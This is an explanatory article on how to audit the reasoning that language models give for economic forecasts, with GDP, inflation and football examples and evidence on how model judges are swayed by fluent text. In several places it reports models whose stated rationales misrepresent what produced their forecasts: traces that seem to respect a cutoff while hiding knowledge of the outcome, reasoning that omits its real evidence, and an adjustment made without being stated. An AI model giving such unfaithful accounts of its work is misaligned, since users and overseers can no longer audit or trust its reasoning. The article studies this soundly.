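# Auditing the economic reasoning behind language models' forecasts

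## What reasons do language models give for economic forecasts, and what can an audit test?

An economic forecast is an estimate of a figure that no statistical office has published yet, such as June's inflation rate, this quarter's growth or unemployment a year from now. Central banks, companies and investors have long paid economists for these estimates. In the past few years, some economists have started to get them from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A user who asks a model for June's inflation rate usually gets a number and a paragraph of explanation, called a *rationale*, which might discuss petrol prices, rents or the central bank's next move. An *audit* of forecast reasoning checks many rationales using a fixed procedure that other people can repeat.

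### From prompt to number

A forecast starts with the prompt, the text that the user gives the model. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) lists what a forecasting prompt normally contains: today's date, the date the forecast is for, the variable, some facts about the economy, and a cutoff date after which the model should use no information. One of the paper's prompts gives the date as 15 May 2005, along with the Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0%), US growth (3.6%) and US inflation (3.5%). The model has to write an explanation and then give a number for the interest rate one year later.

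Kimi-K2 Instruct, a Chinese model, forecast 5.0%. Its rationale was roughly that growth is solid and inflation is above the Fed's comfort zone, so the Fed's next moves will be upward. The Fed usually moves in quarter-point steps and has eight meetings between the two dates, so eight increases would add two points to the starting rate of 3%. Readers can follow and check this reasoning whether or not they agree with the economics.

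Many systems also look things up. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model picks an action (a web search, a calculation or a call to a statistical program), reads the result and picks another, until it stops and gives its forecast. Researchers call such a system an agent. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents, built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, every hour on sixteen US indicators, and let each agent decide when and what to search. Forecasts do not automatically come with reasons. The team instructed the agents to return a single line of figures without any explanation, so when it later checked GPT-5's rationales, it had to take them from the model's reasoning output.

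Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before they answer, with calculations, notes on sources and abandoned ideas. The rationale shown to the reader may be a short and much tidier version of this trace. Some audits examine the trace and others examine the rationale, and this difference matters when comparing their results.

### Point forecasts, probabilities and nowcasts

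A point forecast is a single number, such as 3.2% inflation. A probability forecast attaches a chance to an event (a 70% chance that inflation exceeds 3%) or spreads chances over a range of values. Two economists can both forecast 3.2% when one is nearly certain and the other would not be surprised by 5%, and their point forecasts would not show the difference. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, compared the two kinds using the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, a US survey that dates from 1968. They found that forecasters summarized their probabilities as a single number in different ways, and that this number tended to be more favorable than the middle of the distribution behind it. For an auditor, this means that the two kinds of forecast need different reasons,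 because a rationale for a probability forecast has to justify a degree of confidence as well as the size of a number.

A *nowcast* is an estimate for the current or just-ended period, made before the official release. Nowcasts are useful because official statistics arrive late. The first official figure for US GDP, for example, comes out about a month after the quarter ends. Much of the relevant data is public by then, so a nowcast's rationale can consist largely of arithmetic on known figures. A forecast for next year has to rely much more on claims about how the economy works.

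The usual benchmark for all of these is the *consensus*, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. The best-known panel for US data is Bloomberg's. According to Zhao and colleagues, it draws on about 1,600 forecasters and collects around 80 estimates for the most popular indicators. The consensus is hard to beat partly because a median ignores wild guesses and individual errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Panel members may also have paid data that a web search cannot reach, and some submit their estimates only an hour or two before the release. Zhao and colleagues scored their agents on a scale that sets the consensus at zero and gives more weight to indicators that move share prices. Over releases from December 2025 to May 2026, GPT-5 tied with the consensus at +0.004, and the other three agents scored below zero.

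Still, professional forecasts are harder to beat at some horizons than at others. *Predicting Inflation* (Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, 2010) found that professionals predicted US inflation better than a simple forecast of no change for the current quarter, but only about as well beyond it. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, offer a newer benchmark. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compared prices on one such market, Kalshi, with surveys and other market forecasts. According to Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026), Kalshi was about as accurate as the Bloomberg consensus on unemployment and core inflation (which leaves out food and energy), and more accurate on headline inflation. Matching the consensus on next week's inflation release is therefore difficult, but a model that matches it on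 inflation a year ahead may be no more accurate than someone who repeats the latest figure.

### Soundness, support and faithfulness

Suppose that late in June a model gets a request for that month's annual inflation rate and replies with this invented rationale:

> Annual inflation was 3.0% in May. Petrol makes up 4% of the price index, and its annual inflation rate has risen by 5 percentage points since May. That adds 0.2 points to overall inflation. Other prices are rising as fast as before. The forecast is therefore 3.2%.

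An auditor can put this text to three separate tests.

*Soundness* is whether the facts, calculations and causal claims are correct. The figures pass if inflation was 3.0%, petrol's weight is 4% and petrol's annual rate rose by 5 points, since 4% of 5 is 0.2. If petrol's true weight is 2%, the contribution should be 0.1, and the rationale fails on soundness. It can still pass the other two tests, because 3.2% follows from the wrong weight and the model may well have used that weight to produce the forecast.

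Some sentences are harder to check than a weight in an index. The claim that higher petrol prices will push up wages by the autumn is causal, so an auditor can't settle it by looking at a statistical table. The sentence about other prices is hard to check because nobody has June's full data yet. Before the release, an auditor can judge only whether that sentence is plausible.

*Support* means that the rationale, if true, leads to the number given. The original passes because 3 plus 0.2 is 3.2. If only the last line were changed, to "Forecast: 3.6%", it would fail. An auditor can check this without knowing anything about petrol. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) use an auditor that never sees the right answer and judges only whether the steps support the conclusion. They tested it on mathematics and causal puzzles, not on forecasts. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question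 Answering* (2026) applies a related check within the text, counting a statement as grounded only if earlier statements support it.

Real forecasts often come with reasons too vague to fail a test so clearly. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that collect evidence, weigh it in prose and then attach a probability without calculating it. For example, the rationale that price pressures persist while demand softens is compatible with 3.2%, 2.9% or 3.5%. The paper proposes making the model show its calculation. The model first derives a starting probability from a quantitative model where a suitable one exists, then gives each further piece of evidence a multiplier on the odds. A starting probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and news that doubles the odds makes them 3 to 1, or 75%. Readers can then check how the evidence led to the number,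 provided the pieces of evidence do not overlap and get counted twice. The multipliers are still the model's own estimates, so such a forecast can have perfect support but poor soundness.

*Faithfulness* is whether the text shows what actually produced the forecast. Suppose the model gave the original rationale, with the correct weight and the correct sum, but had taken 3.2% from a news site that reported it as the consensus, then generated the petrol calculation to fit. Every fact is right and the number follows from them, so the rationale is still sound and still supports the forecast. But it is not faithful, and rereading it can't reveal this because the faithful version has the same words.

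To find out, the auditor can run an *ablation*, which removes one piece of evidence from the prompt, here the petrol price, and repeats the forecast. If the answer drops to 3.0%, the petrol price had raised the forecast; if it stays at 3.2%, something else had. The same test applies to the 3.6% version. If that forecast also falls to 3.0% without the petrol price, the rationale named the real driver and only the last step was wrong, so it passes on faithfulness but fails on support. A stricter auditor would still want to know where the extra 0.4 points came from.

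Faithfulness is unusually hard to judge in forecasting. An inconsistent step exposes a flawed mathematical proof, but there is no single correct way to reach an inflation forecast. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) points out that a trace can therefore appear to respect an information cutoff while hiding knowledge of the outcome. Xu and colleagues add that the outcome is unknown when the forecast is made, so it can't be used to catch a conclusion that the preceding steps do not justify.

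### Why accuracy scores are not enough

It is tempting to skip all this and simply count how often the model is right. Two measures do most of that counting.

For point forecasts, *relative error* is the difference between the forecast and the released figure, divided by the figure's typical size. Zhao and colleagues take the typical size to be the average absolute value of the releases in their test period. If the forecast is 3.2%, the release is 3.0% and releases have averaged 2.5%, the relative error is 0.2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.08, or 8%. Dividing by an average instead of the month's released figure keeps the relative error from becoming huge when that figure is close to zero.

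The standard measure for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that inflation exceeds 3%, which happens, and a 60% chance that unemployment rises, which does not. The two terms are 0.04 and 0.36, so the score is 0.20. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasts can also be checked for *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance should happen.

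These scores are useful, but economic outcomes are scarce, so luck can have a large effect on them. The United States normally publishes consumer-price inflation twelve times a year and a first estimate of GDP four times. Zhao and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of nowcasts, but their main results cover five target months and therefore at most five inflation figures. They also turned GPT-5's hourly GDP nowcasts for March into 1,423 small simulated bets, and a single release settled all of them. They name the shortage of releases as a main limitation, which can only be fixed by waiting for more.

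A forecast can also be accurate even if its reasoning is wrong. The version of the invented forecast with the wrong petrol weight overstates petrol's effect by 0.1 points. If rents happen to add 0.1 points that month, inflation comes in at exactly 3.2% and the relative error is zero. The wrong weight will still distort the forecast the next time petrol prices jump.

People use a forecast's reasons as well as its number. A central bank that expects 3.2% inflation because of petrol may decide to wait, since a jump in one price is often temporary. If it expects 3.2% because of wages, it could need to raise interest rates. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, argue that users of forecasting models in general cannot meaningfully audit a prediction if the stated reasoning omits or misrepresents the evidence behind it. This is becoming a practical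 problem. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *Robot economists' rise*, wrote in October that AI's ability to do economic research and analysis has advanced much faster than anyone's understanding of how to oversee it.

### Backtests and live tests

Because new outcomes arrive slowly, researchers often use past ones. In a *backtest*, a model "forecasts" a period whose outcome is already known, as Kimi-K2 did for May 2006. Economists have long tested statistical models this way, refitting them at each step on only the data available at the time. A language model has normally already been trained, so the researcher can only instruct it to ignore what came later.

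A language model's forecast can look skilful only because the model saw the outcome in training, a problem called *lookahead bias*. Kimi-K2 correctly forecast that the Fed's interest rate would be 5% on 15 May 2006, and its rationale reads like ordinary economic reasoning. But neither the correct answer nor the rationale shows whether the model worked out the rate or recalled it from training. None of the models that Eliseev and Seleznev tested passed their checks for lookahead bias.

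In a *live test*, the researcher records the forecast before the outcome exists, so neither the training data nor a web search can contain the outcome. Zhao and colleagues ran live tests, and Cao and colleagues ran them with questions from prediction markets. Live tests are slow. Only about a dozen monthly inflation figures come out in the first year after a model's release, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

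## How is an audit of forecast reasoning carried out?

Most of the work in an audit is choosing which rationales to examine, setting the rules for rating them and checking the raters, so that the findings apply to the model's forecasts in general.

Few teams have audited the reasoning behind economic forecasts, and some of the most detailed designs come from other kinds of forecasting. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) graded the reasons models gave for their answers to prediction-market questions. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) labelled rationales for forecasts of football matches. *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored reasoning traces for forecasts of solar power, electricity demand, traffic, asset prices and drought. These methods would also work on inflation forecasts, though the results may not carry over.

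### Choosing and preparing the texts

A model that forecasts inflation every hour soon produces hundreds of rationales about the same release. If an auditor samples at random from all the rationales, the indicators with the most forecasts will dominate the sample. Auditors therefore usually divide the rationales into groups, for example by model, indicator and horizon, and draw a fixed number from each. For the part of their audit that a person had to read, Schröder and colleagues took 14 rationales from each combination of seven models and two conditions (with and without web search), or 196 in all. A sample drawn this way can still contain near-copies. If fifty rationales for June's inflation repeat the same wrong petrol weight, they count as a single error.

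The auditor next splits each text into claims. The invented petrol rationale contains at least six: May's inflation rate, petrol's weight in the index, the change in petrol's annual rate, the 0.2-point contribution, the assumption about other prices and the final sum. If each claim has its own label, the auditor can report that the weight was wrong but the sum was right. A single label for the whole text can't show where the error is, and it puts long rationales at a disadvantage because they contain more claims that could be wrong. All three teams nevertheless labelled or graded whole texts, which is much quicker.

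The auditor should decide on the error categories before reading the rationales. Otherwise, an auditor who dislikes a model could easily invent a category for whatever looks odd in its rationales and then count how often it appears. Zhang and colleagues had two reviewers check the traces that would train their system, and a trace counted as unsound only if it conflicted with the data, contradicted the answer or contained an invented fact. For an economic audit, the categories might include wrong figures, wrong calculations, forecasts that don't follow from the reasons given and unsupported causal claims.

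Raters should not know the outcome. Once a rater knows that inflation came in at 3.2%, a rationale for 3.2% is likely to look better than it did before. Knowing the model's name can also bias the rating. Schröder and colleagues hid outcomes, accuracy scores and model names from the model that labelled their texts, and Yang and colleagues hid model names and the model judge's scores from their human raters. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers saw what happened next, because one of their criteria was whether the trace's conclusion fitted it. That makes sense for checking training material, but in an audit of forecasts it would make sound reasoning harder to tell from a lucky result.

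### Four ways to label

Human experts can assess the widest range of claims. An economist can judge whether higher petrol prices are likely to push up wages when unemployment is rising, and may notice that a rationale leaves out a tax cut due next month. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, the human auditor read about one in seven of the 1,456 rationales.

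At the other extreme, a program searches each text for words from a list, such as "petrol", "rent" or "Federal Reserve", and labels the text accordingly. This costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, but it detects only that a topic comes up. A simple list would count "petrol played no part in this forecast" as a mention of petrol, and it would not distinguish a true statement about petrol from a false one.

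Recomputing figures and sums with a program is one of the best ways to check them. The program extracts the numbers from the text, compares them with official tables and repeats the calculation, so it would catch both a wrong petrol weight and the claim that 3 plus 0.2 is 3.6. It is well suited to nowcasts, such as those Zhao and colleagues collected from GPT-5. Because statistical offices revise their data, the program needs the official figures as they stood on the day of the forecast. It can't establish whether a correct figure is relevant, whether a causal claim is plausible or whether the rationale omits something important.

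A model judge receives the text with written instructions and returns a label or a score. Like an expert, it can recognize a claim in unfamiliar wording and compare a text with a graph. Like a program, it can get through thousands of rationales in a day. However, it may miss errors that it shares with the model that wrote the text, as well as errors that are well worded.

None of the four can establish faithfulness by reading alone, so that test still needs an ablation or a similar experiment.

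### Measuring agreement between raters

Two raters who label the same texts will sometimes agree by luck. If both call almost every rationale free of errors, they will agree on almost every rationale, whether or not either of them can recognize an error. The usual correction is *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out labels at random, at their own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters look for arithmetic errors in 100 rationales:

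| | Rater B: error | Rater B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: error** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Rater A: no error** | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 84 of the 100 rationales, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.84. Each rater finds errors in 10% of the rationales, so by chance they would both find an error in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and both find none in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is therefore 0.82, and kappa is 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or 0.11. If each rater had found errors in half the rationales and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would have been 0.68. The low value points to a real problem, because both raters flagged only two of the 18 rationales that at least one of them flagged.

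Schröder and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup a day before kickoff, once with web search and once without. To label the models' rationales, they fixed nine categories in advance, including recent form, injuries, betting odds and "generic unsupported claims" (predictions or football clichés with no concrete basis in the text). They labelled all 1,456 rationales twice, once with a word list and once with GLM 5.2, a Chinese language model. One person also labelled 196 of them without seeing the model names or the other labels.

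Agreement between the word list and GLM ranged from 48.0% to 92.7% of texts across categories, with kappas from 0.04 to 0.75. GLM agreed much more closely with the human auditor. In seven categories, they agreed on 89.8% to 100% of texts, with kappas from 0.59 to 1.00. For mentions of the tournament context, agreement was only 57.1% and kappa was 0.25. For generic unsupported claims, agreement was 83.2%, but kappa was only 0.10 because such claims were rare.

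An auditor of reasoning would most like to count unsupported claims. The team found them 18.1 percentage points less often when models could search the web, and the human labels alone also showed a decrease. But GLM labeled the other 1,260 texts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Because only one person checked the labels, we can't tell whether GLM applied the category badly or the category was too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

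Schröder and colleagues note that their labels record only what a rationale mentions, such as injuries. The labels don't establish that the rationale is correct, that the model used the source it cites, that the information changed the forecast or that the text matches the model's private reasoning. They observed a search in only 84.5% of the forecasts for which search was available, so some remarks about recent form may have come from memory. An economic audit could replace the football categories with energy prices, wages, rents and central-bank policy, but the same limits would apply.

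Agreement can be high even after correcting for chance. Zhang and colleagues' two reviewers, both doctoral students, gave the same pass or fail verdict on 96.6% of 1,000 traces. Each passed about 94.5%, so they would have agreed on roughly 90% by chance, and the published rates imply a kappa of about 0.67. Kappa measures only whether raters apply the rules in the same way, so two economists who share a mistaken view of how wages respond to petrol prices can still agree perfectly.

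### Grading five dimensions with a model judge

Yang and colleagues measured the quality of models' reasoning with a benchmark called Prophet Arena. It draws live questions from the prediction market Kalshi on politics, economics, entertainment and other subjects, with sport by far the largest. Every model received the same news summaries and market prices, so none could gain an advantage by searching better. The models had to explain their reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded it from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on five dimensions. To make the grades more consistent, the team set the judge's randomness to its minimum and gave Claude an example evaluation that a human expert had assessed.

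The results for two of the models were:

| Dimension | GPT-5 (high effort) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of sources | 3.69 | 3.57 | 0.12 |
| Extraction of evidence | 3.66 | 3.66 | 0.00 |
| Synthesis of the evidence | 4.14 | 3.19 | 0.95 |
| Agreement between reasoning and prediction | 3.97 | 3.67 | 0.30 |
| Recognition of uncertainty | 3.94 | 3.74 | 0.20 |

GPT-5 and Gemini were about equally good at finding relevant facts in the material, but GPT-5 was much better at combining and weighing them (synthesis). That advantage depended on how long GPT-5 reasoned. At its minimal setting, it scored 3.26 on synthesis, almost the same as Gemini, and 3.58 on agreement between reasoning and prediction, which was lower than Gemini's score.

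To check the judge, people graded 170 of the texts with the same rubric. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.37 to 0.44 points on average, depending on the dimension, and more than 94% were within one point. The within-one-point figure overstates the agreement because it isn't corrected for chance. The stronger models' average scores mostly lie between 3 and 4, so a careless rater who gave every text a 3 or a 4 would also be within a point much of the time. The typical disagreement over a single text is also larger than four of the five gaps in the table. Averaging over many texts reduces random disagreement but wouldn't remove a consistent preference for GPT-5's writing style.

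Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the models tested. It scored its own reasoning 3.41 on average, lower than that of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, so any bias towards its own reasoning was not enough to rank it first.

The scores for agreement between reasoning and prediction measure support. The scores for sources and evidence are somewhat relevant to soundness, but none of the five dimensions tests faithfulness. Yang and colleagues found that asking for structured reasoning did not significantly change forecast accuracy, and concluded that the request mainly produces a structured summary. The judge may therefore have graded how well the model summarized a forecast it would have made anyway.

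### Testing the procedure on texts known to be wrong

An auditor can also plant errors to see whether the raters find them. This involves taking some rationales that are known to be sound, changing a petrol weight in one, reversing a causal claim in another, and mixing them with untouched texts. The results can then correct the main finding. Suppose the raters catch 60% of the planted errors, wrongly flag 5% of the sound texts and flag 20% of the real rationales. The true share with errors is then about

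(0.20 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.27

or 27%. The correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are too obvious, the raters will seem sharper than they are and the corrected figure will be too low.

Zhang and colleagues checked for support in a related way that doesn't require inventing errors. Their system combines a language model with a separate forecasting model. The language model reads the history of a series and a description of an event, such as a weather report or a holiday, and writes a trace. The trace ends with an instruction, for example that the peak will stay well below its usual level, and the forecasting model uses this instruction to produce the numbers.

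GPT-5.4 then scored from 1 to 5 how well each trace fitted the system's own forecast. The team gave it the forecast as a graph and a list of values, but not the outcome. GPT-5.4 also scored each forecast with a trace from another sample chosen at random. The average score was 3.26 with the forecast's own trace and 2.53 with the random one.

Even a trace about something else scored a middling 2.53, probably because a phrase like "a gradual rise followed by a decline" fits many series. That score is the chance level, so only the 0.73 points between it and 3.26 can reflect a link between a particular trace and its forecast. When the same system answered questions about a series, the matching traces scored 4.72 and the mismatched ones 1.45, so the link was much easier to see there than in forecasting.

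The random partner could also come from a different domain, so a trace about Bitcoin might be paired with a forecast of road traffic. A stricter version would pair June's inflation forecast with the rationale for March's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the judge's scores with human raters' scores.

### Do model judges reward fluent text?

The main objection to model judges is that they mistake good writing for good reasoning. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so a judge with this weakness would miss the errors the audit is meant to find. Recent measurements largely support this objection, although they come from factual questions, mathematics, image questions and chatbot answers, not from economic forecasts.

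In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges to accept or reject answers to questions about charts, medical images and other pictures. The judges rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when the same answers came with an ordinary justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect.

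The judges also rejected fewer of the correct answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%). The explanations made them generally more lenient without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a team that looked only at accuracy could easily miss the problem.

This result weakens the evidence from mismatched traces. When Cai and colleagues attached an explanation from a different question, all 14 judges became more likely to reject the answer. Judges evidently notice when an explanation doesn't match the question, but they often accept a relevant explanation that is wrong. GPT-5.4, which Zhang and colleagues used, was among the 14, and a plain justification reduced the share of wrong answers it rejected from 35.4% to 27.1%. Its ability to tell a forecast's own trace from a random one is therefore weak evidence that it would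 catch a plausible mistake.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that a judge's ability greatly affects how it responds to seeing the reasoning behind an answer. On one set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 57.8% of all the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%, apparently because it found mistakes in the reasoning, though it also rejected more of the correct answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger writer, produced the reasoning, even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers.

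Tu and colleagues also tested the effects of fluency and truth separately. When they inserted true but irrelevant facts into otherwise smooth reasoning, nearly every judge became more likely to reject the answer. Inserting false statements had a larger effect. So the judges do respond to truth, but they can also mark down a rationale for clumsy writing alone.

Formatting can also affect a judge's preferences. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a subset of 30 pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Llama 3.3 and the two Gemini models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, so no single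 correction for length would suit every judge. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge in Prophet Arena, was one of the four that preferred formatting. In Prophet Arena it graded one text at a time instead of choosing between two, so the bias may have been smaller, but it could still explain part of the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini.

Better instructions can help. Soumik combined a scoring rubric, step-by-step analysis and a second run with the answers in reverse order, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, still agreed in only 71.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.55. Cai and colleagues tried warning the judges and asking them to solve the question themselves first, with limited and inconsistent results. Asking judges to justify their verdicts is also a weak safeguard, because *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that judges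 take shortcuts their explanations don't mention.

Newer judges may not have this problem. Of the 14 judges Cai and colleagues tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. But Luna became more lenient on a second set of questions, so a good result on one kind of material does not guarantee a good result on another.

The more convincing reply is to ask less of the judge. A program can check the figures and sums, so the judge only has to answer narrow questions, such as whether a sentence agrees with an official table that the auditor supplies. The auditor can then plant errors in fluent prose to measure how lenient the judge is on economic rationales in particular. Without such a test, the judge's count of errors is probably too low.

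## Are the figures and calculations correct, and does the forecast follow from them?

Zhao and colleagues used programs to check the calculations in GPT-5's rationales for its nowcasts. They collected 7,078 rationales from 305 runs, covering target months from June to August 2026. Half of the rationales were under about 262 characters, or two or three short sentences. Each run produced about 23 rationales, and many runs forecast the same few releases, so the collection probably contains many near-copies.

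### What the rationales contain

The team counted how often GPT-5 did four things in its rationales:

| What the rationale does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Names a statistical agency | 3,979 | 56.2% |
| Applies judgement to its own figure | 3,324 | 47.0% |
| States which release of the data it uses | 858 | 12.1% |
| Shows a calculation | 647 | 9.1% |

The third row matters because a growth forecast depends on which version of the last official figure it starts from. If a rationale doesn't state the version, an auditor who finds a mismatch can't easily tell an outdated figure from an invented one.

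Almost all the rationales (98.6%) named a source. They contained 9,430 citations to 167 websites, and 62.1% of the citations were to official statistical sources. The Census Bureau (16.2%) and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (15.9%) were cited most often, followed by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (11.6%), the Federal Reserve (6.1%) and the Institute for Supply Management (5.3%), which surveys purchasing managers. Two sites that publish consensus forecasts together accounted for 5.0%, and Reddit for 2.8%.

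These are mostly good sources for past figures, but the team counted where the citations pointed and did not report checking whether the pages contained the figures.

### Recomputing the calculations

The team extracted 652 calculations from the text and recomputed them, allowing a difference of 2% because GPT-5 usually rounded its results. By this standard, 93.4% were correct and about 43 were not. A second program, written from scratch, found 494 calculations and agreed on 94.7% of them. In 399 of the 494, GPT-5 combined three or more numbers, so it was doing more than repeating a figure it had looked up.

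GPT-5's arithmetic is evidently good, but the 93.4% is a share of calculations, and nine in ten rationales contained none. The team also tested its program on three calculations it knew to be wrong, and the program rejected all three. That test is very small, so a program that missed a quarter of wrong calculations would still pass it 42% of the time.

The more serious limitation is that the program takes the numbers and the formula from the rationale itself, so it would not catch the wrong petrol weight in the invented example.

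### When the forecast differs from the calculation

In 604 rationales, the team found both a calculation it could check and a stated forecast. The two numbers differed in about 420 of these (69.5%). A forecast can differ from the calculation and still be well supported. The calculation may give last month's growth while the forecast is for this month, or it may be an intermediate step, like the 0.2 points that petrol adds to inflation. There may also be a good reason to depart from the calculated figure, such as a strike that began after the data came out.

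GPT-5 often gave reasons of this kind. Of the 420 rationales in which the numbers differed, 40.0% contained language about an adjustment and 40.5% contained language about the period ahead. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many contained both, but at least 80 contained neither, because the two shares add up to only 80.5%.

There is also evidence that adjustments can help. Cao and colleagues' system starts with a calculated probability, then adjusts it by multiplying the odds. They compared its forecasts with and without these adjustments, using GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash on live questions that closed in April and May 2026. The adjustments improved the Brier score for every model on all three sets of questions, which covered subjects such as share prices, cryptocurrencies and sport.

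But in their system, the agent must justify each adjustment by showing that the new evidence isn't already in the starting calculation, merging factors that share a cause, and putting a number on each remaining factor. GPT-5 had no such rules for its nowcasts. The team's figures include a phrase like "mixed signals" as a reason, even if it could not justify an adjustment of that size.

### A GDP forecast, step by step

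Zhao and colleagues print one rationale in which GPT-5 forecasts the level of inflation-adjusted US GDP in the second quarter of 2026. They use it to illustrate how the model looks up a figure, calculates and then adjusts. The criticisms below are not theirs.

GPT-5 started from a first-quarter level of $24,066.0 billion and assumed growth of 1.3% "SAAR", which stands for seasonally adjusted annual rate. It multiplied:

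24,066.0 × 1.013 ≈ 24,379

Then, because of weak industrial production and high inflation, it decided to "shave modestly" and gave a forecast of $24,050 billion.

The multiplication is correct, but it adds a whole year's growth to a single quarter. As the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) explains, an annual rate shows how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace continued for four quarters:

annual rate = (this quarter's level ÷ last quarter's level)⁴ − 1

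To get one quarter's growth from an annual rate of 1.3%, GPT-5 should have taken the fourth root of 1.013, which is about 1.0032:

24,066.0 × 1.0032 ≈ 24,144

One quarter's growth is therefore about $78 billion, and GPT-5 added $313 billion.

The adjustment creates a second problem. GPT-5 cut $329 billion from the calculated figure, which is more than the growth it had just added. The forecast is therefore $16 billion below the starting level, which implies that GDP shrank at an annual rate of about 0.3%. But the rationale describes an economy losing momentum while still growing, and any forecast between 24,066 and 24,144 would have fitted that description. GPT-5 may have noticed that 24,379 was too high and corrected for it without saying so, but we can't tell from the text alone.

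The starting level also appears to be wrong. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)*, a page in the St. Louis Fed's public database, listed the first quarter at $24,180.4 billion on 25 June 2026. GPT-5's figure is much closer to the previous quarter's $24,055.7 billion. An early estimate of the first quarter is unlikely to explain the difference, because the first official growth estimate for that quarter, 2.0%, implies a level of about $24,175 billion. Measured from the official level, the forecast of $24,050 billion implies that GDP shrank at an annual rate of about 2.1%.

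According to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5%, or 0.4% over the quarter. GPT-5's assumed growth rate of 1.3% was therefore close, but the model made an error when it converted that rate into a level of GDP. Growth of 1.5% from the official starting point gives about $24,271 billion, so the forecast was 0.9% too low. That error is large relative to quarterly changes in GDP, which are rarely much more than 1%, and the forecast also got the direction of change wrong.

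Different checks would have given very different verdicts on this rationale:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Recompute the multiplication as written | Pass |
| Compare the starting level with the official table | Fail: 24,180.4, not 24,066.0 |
| Check that the formula suits an annual rate | Fail: the result should be 24,144 |
| Look for a stated reason for the adjustment | Pass |
| Convert the forecast back into growth | Fail: GDP falls |
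| Compare the forecast level with the outcome | 0.9% too low |

The wrong starting level and the wrong formula are failures of soundness. The forecast of a fall is a failure of support.

Even with the right formula, the team's program would have accepted GPT-5's 24,379 as close enough to the correct 24,144. Its 2% tolerance is reasonable for rounded results, but 2% of US GDP is about $480 billion, six times the growth that GPT-5 should have added. An auditor who compared the growth instead of the levels would have seen that GPT-5's growth was four times as large as it should have been.

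Errors can also offset one another. The starting level was too low and the added growth was too high, so the unadjusted 24,379 was $108 billion from the outcome. Correcting the formula alone gives 24,144, which is $127 billion away, while correcting both gives about 24,259, which is $12 billion away. An auditor who judged the calculation by its result would therefore have preferred the wrong formula.

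This is a single rationale, and nobody has measured how often GPT-5 makes these mistakes in its nowcasts. But *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tested three AI systems on questions about business documents, lists errors in converting to annual rates among the common arithmetic failures. Some models also ignored a formula specified in the prompt. In one case, a model gave a company's revenue as $2,949 million when the figure in the filing it had received was $2,977 million. An error of this size, about 1%, would also pass a 2% tolerance.

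### Do the cited pages contain the figures?

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to pages that don't exist from citations to pages that exist but don't support the claim. A program can easily find broken links, but somebody has to read the page to check whether it supports the claim.

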